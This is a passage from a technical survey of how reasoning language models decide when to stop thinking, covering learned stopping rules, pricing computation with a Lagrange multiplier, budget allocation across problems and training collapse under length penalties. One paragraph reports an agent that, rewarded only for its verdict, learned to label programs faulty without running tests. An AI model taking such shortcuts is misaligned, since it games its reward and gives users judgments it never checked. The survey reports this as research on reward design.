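| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 92.3%, 1,126 | 92.0%, 1,055 | 89.4%, 728 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 67.5%, 6,001 | 67.4%, 5,958 | 66.0%, 5,617 |
| DRPO-7B, GSM8K | 91.5%, 398 | 90.5%, 338 | 91.0%, 322 |
| DRPO-7B, MATH-500 | 85.6%, 1,096 | 85.8%, 1,009 | 85.7%, 807 |
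| DRPO-7B, AIME | 44.4%, 4,359 | 44.4%, 4,354 | 36.9%, 2,006 |

OS-Pruner was clearly better on the two easier benchmarks with R1-Distill-7B. Its advantage was smaller with GPT-OSS-20B. On that model, FlashThink, a competing method that uses a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient, was slightly more accurate on average at almost the same length.

On AIME, OS-Pruner halved the length of DRPO-7B's reasoning but lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Ehab and colleagues report each method at the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length. Their printed scores fit a weaker penalty for lost accuracy than the one in their published formula. Under the published formula, the AIME result would score worse than not shortening the reasoning.

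### Predicting first and pricing later

OS-Pruner learns what to look for in the reasoning and how to weigh it against λ in a single process, so its creators trained a separate version for each λ. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, split the process in two. Their method, BELT, first trains a small network on the frozen model's hidden states to predict four things:

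- *Now*: the model would be right if it answered now.
- *End*: the model will be right if it finishes reasoning.
- *Later*: the model will have a correct answer at some later point, even if it then abandons it.
- *Same*: the current answer matches the one the model will finish with.

None of these depends on λ, because the per-token penalty doesn't affect what a frozen model would write next. For a given λ, the second stage fits a stopping rule to the predictions. In this stage, BELT learns from the recorded lengths of complete traces instead of predicting how many tokens remain.

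In its simplest form, the stopping rule is a weighted sum with six adjustable numbers, so one can see what it learned by reading them. When λ is low, the rule depends mostly on the length of the reasoning so far. When λ is high, it tends to stop if *Same* is high and continue if *End* is high, while *Now* matters little. In line with the theory, it therefore stops when finishing is unlikely to improve on the current answer, rather than when the current answer is probably right.

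The table shows the share of tokens saved when accuracy may fall by at most one percentage point, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks not used in training.

| Stopping rule | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Small probe with a threshold | 25.5% | 29.2% |
| OS-Pruner, trained once, adjustable threshold | 36.9% | 47.5% |
| OS-Pruner, trained for five values of λ | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| BELT | 46.0% | 54.1% |

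On the Qwen model, BELT matched but did not outperform the five versions of OS-Pruner, using a single trained network. On the OLMo model, BELT took about 1/55 as long to train as the five versions combined. Training one network instead of five accounts for a factor of five. The rest comes from BELT's smaller network, which trained about 11 times faster than a single version of OS-Pruner.

Separate training also avoids a trap. When Ni and colleagues trained BELT's network directly on reward minus token costs, it learned either to stop at once or never to stop. The training signal at each point is multiplied by

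P(reaching this point) × P(stop) × (1 − P(stop))

If the probability of stopping rises to 0.99, the product of the last two factors falls from its maximum of 0.25 to about 0.01, and the rule hardly ever reaches later points. The signal that could correct the mistake therefore almost vanishes. Predicting correctness avoids this problem because a wrong prediction produces a strong signal even at points the rule would rarely reach.

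A rule that used BELT's extra predictions saved 9 to 17 percentage points more tokens than one that used only *Now* and the length so far. Most of that gain probably comes from *End*, because removing *Same* lowered the reward by less than 0.01 at every λ tested, and removing *Later* changed it even less.

BELT also transferred from mathematics to programming without retraining. On an older set of coding problems, it saved 38% of the Qwen model's tokens while losing at most one point of accuracy. The five versions of OS-Pruner also saved 38%, and the single version saved 15%.

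### Training the model's own stop signal

A reasoning model already stops itself by writing a special token that ends its reasoning. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trains the probability of that token directly. This changes the model's weights, so the stopping rule is only partly separate from the reasoning, but like OS-Pruner, *Settle* learns when to stop from labelled points in completed traces.

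The labels mark where an answer becomes stable, meaning that it matches every later answer the model would give if interrupted. In one trace, the model reached the correct answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens, changed it to 106, and then held to 107 from token 1,573 onward. Settle would label the first 107 "continue" and every checked point from token 1,573 onward "stop". *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler label, the point where the model's final answer first appears, which here is the first 107.

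Stability labels don't require a known correct answer. If the model settles on a wrong answer, the label is still "stop", because the rest of the trace did not correct it. Dong and colleagues chose a similar label for their learned rule, which counts stopping as safe if the current answer is right or if full reasoning would be wrong anyway.

Brown and colleagues labelled 1,000 traces from only 50 problems, and training took about an hour on one graphics processor. At all points in a trace other than the labelled ones, a penalty kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model usually repeated the stop token or gave no final answer, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

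The main comparison used Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, with a 16,384-token limit. One alternative was to train the model to imitate the same traces, cut off at the first stable answer. Another was to keep the model frozen and train a separate controller for it on the same labels.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,829 |
| Imitation of shortened traces | 87.5% | 2,345 |
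| Imitation, kept close to the original model | 93.0% | 3,884 |
| Separate controller | 90.5% | 4,038 |
| Settle, weaker pressure to stop | **94.4%** | 2,904 |
| Settle, stronger pressure to stop | 93.6% | 2,355 |

Settle scored 1.42 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.42 to 2.49) than the better version of imitation and used 25.2% fewer tokens. Imitation trains on one sequence of words with one stopping point, whereas Settle trains on up to 40 stop-or-continue decisions in each trace. The separate controller was an older and simpler design than OS-Pruner or BELT, so its poor result is weak evidence against separate rules in general.

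Settle scores slightly higher than the original model because it finishes more often within the token limit. When Brown and colleagues forced an answer from each unfinished response, the original model scored half a point higher than Settle.

Training added information to the stop token's probability. Brown and colleagues tested how well this probability separates points in the reasoning where the answer is correct and stable from other points, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.53 and the trained one 0.83. The token savings transferred to other benchmarks more reliably than the accuracy did. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on OlympiadBench but fell by 2.6 on AMC23 and 3.7 on Minerva. Using fewer tokens did not always save much time. With 32 problems running at once, total time fell by only 7%.

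### Stopping before each action

An agent that shops online or plays a text game reasons before every action, so it has to decide when to stop reasoning many times in one task. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents StreamStop, a stopping rule for this setting. A small frozen language model reads the reasoning of the agent's larger model as it appears, and a trained component decides every 16 tokens whether to continue. StreamStop reads only text, so it doesn't need access to the larger model's hidden states.

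The stopping rule receives a reward of γᵗ for stopping at checkpoint t if the agent's action at that point matches the one the agent would choose after full reasoning, and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ replaces λ. At γ = 0.99, another 160 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a match by about 11%, for instance from 0.80 to 0.89. Oh and Lee trained the rule with many values of γ, so a user can change the trade-off without retraining.

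The table gives the success rate and the reasoning tokens per task. The fixed budget is the largest that Oh and Lee report for each case. WebShop is a simulated shop, and ScienceWorld is a text game with simple science experiments.

| Task and model | Full reasoning | Fixed budget | StreamStop, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0%, 5,945 | 39.0%, 3,348 | 42.8%, 3,464 |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5%, 5,374 | 31.5%, 1,897 | 36.3%, 3,263 |
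| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1%, 45,380 | 49.0%, 14,628 | 49.2%, 21,665 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1%, 10,980 | 45.4%, 6,500 | 46.1%, 8,977 |

Only the first row compares StreamStop with a fixed budget at nearly the same number of tokens, and its success rate was 3.8 points higher. With the same model in ScienceWorld, a smaller fixed budget reached 50.1% with 12,562 tokens, so adaptive stopping had no visible benefit there.

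The reward may be part of the reason. It is calculated separately for each decision, so it leaves out the later steps that a poor action can make necessary. It also favors matching the full-reasoning action even when that action is a mistake. Oh and Lee reduced this problem by training only on successful episodes, but the training data may then lack the situations that follow a bad early stop.

### What separation gains and loses

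A frozen reasoner keeps all its other abilities, and changing λ requires at most refitting a small rule. A separate rule can also be added to a model that has already learned to be brief. On MATH-500, OS-Pruner cut DRPO-7B's reasoning by another 26% with almost no change in accuracy.

A rule that only stops the model cannot improve its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best stopping point in each trace, to measure how much accuracy perfect stopping could add. Accuracy rose by only 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, while token use fell by 39%. The main benefit of stopping early is therefore the computation it saves.

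Retraining a model can save more tokens than adding a stopping rule, because it can also shorten the useful steps. In Ehab and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-7B with OS-Pruner averaged 71.1% accuracy with 3,671 tokens. DRPO-7B, the version retrained for brevity, averaged 73.8% with 1,951 tokens and no stopping rule.

A stopping rule also needs information from the model it stops. OS-Pruner and BELT need hidden states, which companies rarely expose for their commercial models. StreamStop needs the reasoning text, which companies may also hide. To test StreamStop on Gemini, Oh and Lee had to turn off the model's own reasoning and have it write out a plan instead. Ehab and colleagues also found that interrupting a model doesn't always end its reasoning. When interrupted very early, R1-Distill-7B and DRPO-7B often continued reasoning in the answer itself unless the prompt forced them to give only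 a final answer.

Learned rules can also fail on new material. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained TERMINATOR for five models, it lowered one model's accuracy on mathematics and science from 76.6% to 28.6%. Dong and colleagues tuned rules on one benchmark and used them on another. In 18 of 44 cases, the rules spoiled more than the permitted 5% of answers. Retuning on the new benchmark fixed this every time.

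Even on familiar questions, the rule learned by Dong and colleagues saved 22.7% of tokens on average, barely more than the 20.5% saved by a fixed budget. With Qwen3-32B, the rule saved 17 percentage points more than the budget on grade-school mathematics but 14 points less on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions. They therefore recommend testing both on a sample of the questions the system will receive and using whichever saves more.

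A separate controller can do more than stop the reasoning. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read another model's reasoning and, after each paragraph, either let it continue or tell it to be more concise, skip ahead or conclude. With R1-Distill-7B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 59.0%, with 47% fewer tokens. Without further training, the same controller raised Qwen3-14B from 71.0% to 74.1% but left a 32-billion-parameter R1 model at about 62%. It roughly halved the length of the reasoning in all three cases. These results suggest that a separate controller can improve a frozen model's reasoning if it can steer as well as stop, though the improvement depends on the model.

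## How should the price of computation be set?

A designer has to choose λ whether the model stops itself or a separate rule stops it. *Imagine-then-Plan* used 0.2 per imagined step, and Chang and colleagues used 0.0002 or 0.0005 per token. These values can't be compared, because λ converts computation into task reward and so depends on how each is measured. If a designer multiplies every task reward by ten and leaves λ at 0.06, a step of thinking has to raise the chance of a right answer by only 0.6 percentage points instead of six. For the same reason, Orenstein and colleagues needed a different λ for each Atari game.

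The rate λ can sometimes be set from monetary values. If a right answer is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $10, then λ is 0.00001 per token, and another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. But later tokens take more computation, because a language model processes each new token partly by attending to the earlier ones. *Think or Remember* (2026) calculates that for Qwen3.6-27B, attention becomes the larger part of the computation once the context exceeds 124,000 tokens. At that point a token takes about twice as much computation as one at the start. A constant λ is therefore reasonable for a short chain of thought but too low for the late tokens of a long agent run.

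### From a budget to a price

Often nobody knows what a right answer is worth, but there is a clear limit on computation, such as the number of processors a company owns. The limit then determines the price. Let pᵢ(nᵢ) be the chance of solving problem i after nᵢ steps. The task is to maximise

Σ pᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ ≤ B

where B is the total budget. (A limit on the average works the same way.) The budget ties the problems together, because a step spent on one is lost to the others. The method of Lagrange multipliers removes the tie by replacing the limit with a charge of λ per step:

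maximise Σ [ pᵢ(nᵢ) − λnᵢ ]

Each term now involves only one problem and is the objective from the first section. Suppose that for some λ, the allocation with the highest total after the charge uses exactly B steps. Then no other allocation within the budget can solve more problems on average. If one did, it would use at most B steps, so its charge would be no larger and its total after the charge would be higher, which contradicts the assumption.

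Where nᵢ can vary smoothly, every problem that gets some computation satisfies pᵢ′(nᵢ) = λ, which means the last unit spent on each adds the same amount. If one problem gained more from its last unit than another, moving a unit to it from the other would increase the total. One more unit of budget would also add λ, which economists call the budget's shadow price.

The next table gives two problems that share six steps.

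| Steps | A solved | Gain | B solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

An equal split solves 0.84 + 0.58 = 1.42 problems on average. But the third step on A adds only 0.04, while a fourth on B would add 0.08. Moving that step from A to B raises the total to 1.46, the best possible. Any λ between 0.05 and 0.08 produces this allocation, with no need to compare the problems directly.

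A designer can find λ by search. At 0.11 the two problems use four steps, which is too few. At 0.045 they use seven, and at 0.07 they use six. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that average computation never increases as λ increases, so repeatedly halving the search range converges on the right value.

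They also claim that the allocation found this way is exactly optimal, which isn't true in general. Suppose one problem gains 0.6 from three steps and nothing from fewer, another gains 0.1 from a single step, and the budget is two steps. If λ is below 0.1, the two problems get four steps in total. If λ is between 0.1 and 0.2, only the first problem gets its three steps, and if λ is above 0.2, neither gets any. No λ gives the best allocation within the budget, which is one step on the second problem. The loss is at most about what one problem can gain, so it hardly matters when thousands of problems share a budget.

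In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, a unit of computation was one sampled answer, and the model gave its majority answer after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples. They found the best number of samples for each training question at the chosen λ, then trained a small classifier to predict it from features such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty. On 200 MATH questions, limited to an average of three samples per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5% with the classifier and 53.4% with randomly chosen numbers of samples. The best allocation in hindsight scored 58.6%, but that is probably too high, because each 16-sample accuracy came from only three votes and picking the best number for each question partly selects for luck.

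### Problems that should get nothing

Charging the same price for computation on every problem does not always allocate the most computation to the hardest ones. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the token limit of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found that accuracy followed S-shaped curves. On hard questions, it stayed near zero up to some threshold, then rose quickly and levelled off. The best allocation for such a question is zero unless the eventual gain exceeds λ times the whole length, including the unproductive start.

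CLEAR predicts each question's threshold, searches for the price λ that uses up the budget, and abandons questions whose expected benefit doesn't justify the tokens they need at that price. When tokens were scarce, it achieved up to three times the accuracy of an equal split. Its curves are rough because it assumes that questions differ only in their thresholds and estimates each threshold from the typical length of the model's solutions. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) derives a similar pattern for repeated sampling. With a single price for all questions, the easiest and the hopeless ones get the minimum of one sample each, and the remaining samples go to the questions in between.

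### Adjusting λ during training

A model's use of tokens changes as it learns, so a λ that meets the budget at the start of training may miss it later. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, therefore update λ after every batch:

λ ← λ + η × (average length / B − 1)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With B = 2,000 tokens and η = 0.01, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.005, and one that averages 1,500 lowers it by 0.0025. λ never falls below zero, and it has a ceiling so that a long right answer still earns more than a short wrong one.

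Penalizing every token in this way made the model's answers shrink to almost nothing early in training. LACONIC instead penalizes only tokens beyond B, so an answer of 4,000 tokens loses λ and one of 1,000 loses nothing. This keeps training stable but departs from the derivation, in which every token has the same price. Liu and colleagues prove that the departure lowers the reward by at most B divided by the maximum answer length. With their settings, this bound is weak because it allows a loss of about half the largest possible reward.

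In practice the method lost much less. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, dropped from 51.1% to 50.3% accuracy while its token use fell from 5,176 to 2,462, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone, under the same 4,000-token training limit, gave 48.4% accuracy with 3,484 tokens.

The trained models exceeded their budgets on the benchmarks. With B = 1,000, answers averaged 1,643 tokens. One likely reason is that the tests allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. Another is that tuning λ holds average use to the budget only on the questions used for tuning. On harder questions, a model may use more computation at the same λ, and would then need a higher λ to keep to the budget.

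*Leash* (2025) uses the same kind of update with a target of 4,000 tokens. A designer who cares more about accuracy can adjust the price based on accuracy instead. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the length penalty while accuracy is above a reference level and lowers it when accuracy falls below that level. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem by minimizing reasoning length while keeping accuracy above a floor, again with a multiplier.

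### Should thinking be cheaper on hard problems?

Many designers charge less per token on hard problems. In the Adaptive Length Penalty of Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, the model attempts each training question K times, and the reward is

R = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − β × tokens × max(solve rate, 1/K)

With 16 attempts per question, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it never solves. Under a test limit of 4,096 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's answers to MATH questions became 72% shorter, and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. Its answers to AIME questions became 42% shorter, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%.

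The sliding price probably did not cause this pattern. Xiang and colleagues set β to 10⁻⁷, so a 10,000-token answer to an always-solved question loses 0.001 in reward. A penalty that small can matter only because GRPO rescales rewards, and this rescaling already pushes hardest for brevity on questions the model always solves. A uniform β of the same size would have had much the same effect. On questions the model never solves, rescaling would even cancel the lower price, because only length then distinguishes the answers.

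In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) separately penalize an answer's total length and its use of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to mark second thoughts. Their method, ARLCP, treats an answer with at most 40 such words as simple and gives reflection a weight of 0.05 and length a weight of 0.15. It treats an answer with more than 80 such words as hard and swaps the weights. Reflection gets the larger weight on hard problems because Yu and colleagues found that long strings of second thoughts usually accompanied wrong answers.

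ARLCP's adaptive weights contributed little. They raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 5.8 points and shortened its answers by 53.1%, compared with 5.5 points and 47.5% for fixed weights of 0.1 each. ARLCP also estimates a question's difficulty from the model's answer, so an easy question counts as hard if the answer rambles.

The Lagrange derivation does not support a discount. If every token costs the same and all right answers are equally valuable, λ should be the same for every problem. At that price, hard problems that benefit from more thinking already get more of it. In the table above, a large enough discount on B would move one more step from A to B. That step adds 0.10 on A but only 0.05 on B, so the total would fall from 1.46 to 1.41, slightly worse than the equal split.

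*CODA* (2026) defends question-dependent prices by assuming that, at any given length, harder questions gain at least as much from further computation as easier ones. But if that were true, a common price would already give harder questions more computation. The assumption also fails for questions the model can't solve, which gain nothing from more computation. A designer may still care more about hard problems, but it's clearer to state that preference in the reward. Doubling the reward for solving a problem has the same effect on the best stopping point as halving its price λ.

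The discount is easier to justify as a correction for the way models learn. The derivation treats the success curves as fixed, but training changes them. A model that rarely solves a hard question is penalized for every long attempt and rarely rewarded, so it may learn to give up before it discovers a method that works. Part of the value of long attempts during training is that they improve the model's later ability. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies this reasoning most directly, by switching the length penalty off until the model's accuracy on a question passes a threshold and then increasing it as accuracy improves.

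These two views imply different outcomes at the end of training. If the discount only corrects for learning, a designer should be able to phase it out once the model has learned what it can, and accuracy should improve for the same total number of tokens. If performance on solvable hard problems collapsed again when all problems had the same price, the discount would have to be permanent.

### Prices, limits and effort settings after training

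A price fixed in training is inconvenient when the supply of computation varies over the day. One remedy is to give the agent the price λ as an input, as Budd and colleagues did with their planner. BELT instead refits a small stopping rule for each λ. For language models, *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) pairs prompts such as "[Response Length: LONG]" with different penalty functions during training, so the user can later choose a penalty by choosing a prompt. Unlike a requested number of tokens, a price lets the model think longer on some questions than on others.

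Another option is a soft limit, which penalizes only the tokens past a set length. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) used one in *StartLux-Decision* to train models that choose among listed options and report a probability for each. The models answer at once when they are at least 90% confident and otherwise reason for up to 4,096 tokens. The reward is the improvement in the quality of the probabilities, minus 0.0001 for each token past the soft limit.

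The table shows the effect on the 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary accuracy and length come from 2,986 held-out questions. Pair accuracy comes from DecisionPivot, a test of rule-following and calculation made up of pairs of nearly identical cases. The model must get both cases in a pair right.

| Soft limit in training | Tokens | Ordinary accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
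| 512 tokens | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| 3,072 tokens | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | **61.7%** |

A 512-token limit lowers accuracy only on DecisionPivot, where the model's reasoning had averaged about 2,100 tokens before this training, so the problem can't be seen in ordinary accuracy. Even the 3,072-token limit lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the DecisionPivot cases that had needed between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens. The 9-billion-parameter model, by contrast, improved from 53.3% to 59.9% with that limit, largely because it had often run out of tokens before finishing. A designer therefore has to test a soft limit on the problems that will require the longest reasoning.

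Users of commercial models usually see a named level of effort instead of a price or limit on computation. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares two such levels, "high" and "xhigh", for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Reasoning made up 76.7% of the cost of generated text at the lower level and 85.5% at the higher. If the final answers stayed the same length, the model did about 80% more reasoning at the higher level. Across the models studied, higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy.

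Choosing a level implies a price for computation, even if the user never calculates it. Suppose a higher level uses 5,000 more tokens per question and raises accuracy by one percentage point. Each additional right answer then takes 500,000 extra tokens, so the higher level makes sense only if a right answer is worth that much computation to the user.

### Can models ration a shared budget?

If a model could apply one price across problems, nobody would need to divide its budget for it. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The model sees every problem and its point value at the start and has a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It may work in any order, skip problems or return to them. The researchers made 50 exams of each length and repeated them with different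 orders and point values. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

When problems have point values vᵢ, the best allocation satisfies vᵢ × pᵢ′(nᵢ) = λ, so a problem worth twice as many points justifies continuing for half the gain in probability. The models did not allocate computation this way.

| | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
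|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Problems seriously attempted (open-weight models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split, in points | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

An agent with the right λ could work through an exam in any order, because it would leave each problem when the expected gain in reward no longer justified more computation. These models worked in order but stayed too long on the early problems and ran out of tokens for the later ones.

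To find which problems were most worth attempting, Fan and colleagues gave each model every problem separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and ranked the problems it solved by points per token. In one set of ten-problem exams, the problems a model attempted matched the top of this ranking 59% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and matched the earliest problems in the exam 76% of the time. Models spent about a third of their tokens on problems they had failed even with the large separate budget.

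When the easy problems were worth the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points. Most of the open-weight models scored about the same in either order.

Telling the models to plan their token use helped them reach more problems. In 20-problem exams, the open-weight models seriously attempted 54% of the problems instead of 40%, but point values still had almost no effect on how they divided their tokens. They spread tokens more evenly instead of using more on the problems where extra tokens would gain the most points.

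When given 20 problems together, all seven models scored lower than when they received each problem alone with a twentieth of the budget. Part of that gap may come from problems in the same prompt interfering with one another.

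## Why does training with a computation cost go wrong?

Training can go wrong even with a sensible λ. In the first section's examples, the agents chose between steps with fixed benefits. During training those benefits change, and λ influences which steps the agent practises. This can lead to collapse, in which the agent almost stops thinking and its task performance falls.

### Brevity is easier to learn than good thinking

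A model can shorten its reasoning simply by becoming more likely to stop. Reasoning usefully takes much longer to learn, because it depends on which steps the model takes. Until the model learns this, thinking lowers its reward with little benefit.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that shows how much timing matters. A small transformer has to work out whether the product of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, is positive or negative. A quarter of its training examples show the product calculated one number at a time, and the rest give only the answer. The model learns to calculate correctly in the long format, but its short answers remain guesses. It writes a long answer a quarter of the time and guesses correctly in half of the other cases, so it is right 62.5% of the time.

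Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness then raised accuracy to 100% very quickly. Long answers were right more often, so training made them more common. When reinforcement learning began too early, answers grew longer but the model sometimes failed to learn the task.

Suppose we add a penalty of λ = 0.002 per token. A long answer has 49 more tokens than a short one, so it is worth writing only if it is right at least about 60% of the time. A model whose long answers are still right only half the time would learn to guess, and would then write too few long answers to get better at them. A little later in training, when long answers are nearly always right, the same λ would do no harm. The 2017 metacontroller faced the same problem. Its entropy bonus prevented this but caused over-pondering. The Breakout agent's decision rate also fell early in training, but it recovered without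 help.

Language models also learn brevity first. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, with one point for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the model earned almost the full length reward, while its correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

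Giving length less weight barely helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better, as the AIME results for the larger model show.

| Training method | Answers that can earn the length point | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
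|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | All | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | All | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Right answers only | **57.7%** | 12.3% |

A model can't collect this version of the length reward by guessing briefly, so it has to solve problems first. More answers run over the limit, however, and the model still has an incentive to cut reasoning on questions it already solves. (GDPO differs from GRPO in how it combines the two rewards, which comes up again below.)

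An agent can stop thinking even without a penalty on computation, if it can earn most of its reward some other way. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent called ARBITER to run tests on a program and judge whether the program is correct. In a trial run, they rewarded only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the agent could usually be right by calling a program faulty without testing it. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. A penalty on each test would have made this problem worse. Deng and colleagues then changed the reward for faulty programs, so that the agent could earn three-quarters of it only by finding an input that makes the program fail.

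### Penalising the length of wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reward formulas by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. In the main comparison, right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and wrong answers had a length term with a weight between 0 and 0.10. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and used an average of 5,553 tokens.

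| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a weight above zero collapsed, even at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on right answers.

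A likely cause is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each loses 0.01 × tokens / 8,192, where 8,192 is the maximum length in training. The rewards range only from −0.0012 to −0.0049, but after normalisation the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. They would be the same if the penalty's weight were 0.10 instead of 0.01. The shortest wrong answer is reinforced more strongly than a right answer in a group where half the answers are right, which has an advantage of +1.00. The weight also cancels out when all the answers are right, as an earlier section described, but in that case training at least reinforces a right answer.

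When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the weight on the computation cost still controls how much an answer's length affects its advantage. If 70% of the answers are right, the advantages of two wrong answers whose lengths differ by 3,000 tokens differ by only about 0.008.

Lee and colleagues also blame normalisation. They describe a steady pull towards shorter wrong answers in groups that mix right and wrong answers, and occasional very large updates from groups that are all wrong. On a question the model solves one time in five, 2.8% of groups of 16 are all wrong. The updates from these groups are a problem because they stay at full size however small the difference in length. Lee and colleagues wrongly argue that the updates grow without limit as the answers approach the same length. No normalised advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, and their own formula for a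 group of two gives exactly 1.

Their evidence against penalising wrong answers is also weaker than it looks. They ran each positive weight only once, and one of the two runs with a weight of zero collapsed as well. In addition, the wrong-answer term they print is

−weight × (1 − tokens / maximum length)

which takes more from short wrong answers than from long ones. That is the opposite of what their analysis assumes. If they trained with the printed formula, all-wrong groups pushed the model towards longer answers, and something else shortened them.

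Lee and colleagues ran a clearer test with a penalty of 0.3 × tokens / maximum length on every answer, which does favour short wrong answers. This run ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. But it also favoured short right answers, as did every other run that collapsed, and this could explain all the collapses. They accept that shortening right answers too much can also cause collapse.

Other work supports removing the length reward from wrong answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports higher accuracy and shorter answers when only right answers can earn a reward for being short. When wrong answers can earn it too, a short wrong answer and a long right one may receive similar rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors discounting over a penalty per token, because a model can limit its total penalty by stopping before it has solved the problem. If a wrong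 answer earns zero, discounting leaves its reward at zero whatever its length. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) keeps a penalty on wrong answers but applies it only close to the maximum length, so shortening a wrong answer that already ends well before the limit doesn't increase its reward.

These remedies leave the pressure to shorten answers to questions the model always gets right. To control this pressure, Lee and colleagues developed ACOER, which gives a brevity bonus only to right answers and compares their length with a budget 15% below the recent average for right answers. It cuts the bonus by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps, and otherwise raises it by 2%. After training, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens.

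This result comes from one run of one small model, and one of the two runs without these controls also avoided collapse. Reducing the adjustable bonus also relieves the pressure only in groups with both right and wrong answers, because GRPO cancels out the bonus's size when all 16 answers are right.

### Combining length and correctness in one score

Problems remain when the length penalty applies only to right answers. Suppose a right answer receives a reward of 1 − 0.0005 × tokens, a wrong answer receives 0, and training compares each reward with the group's average.

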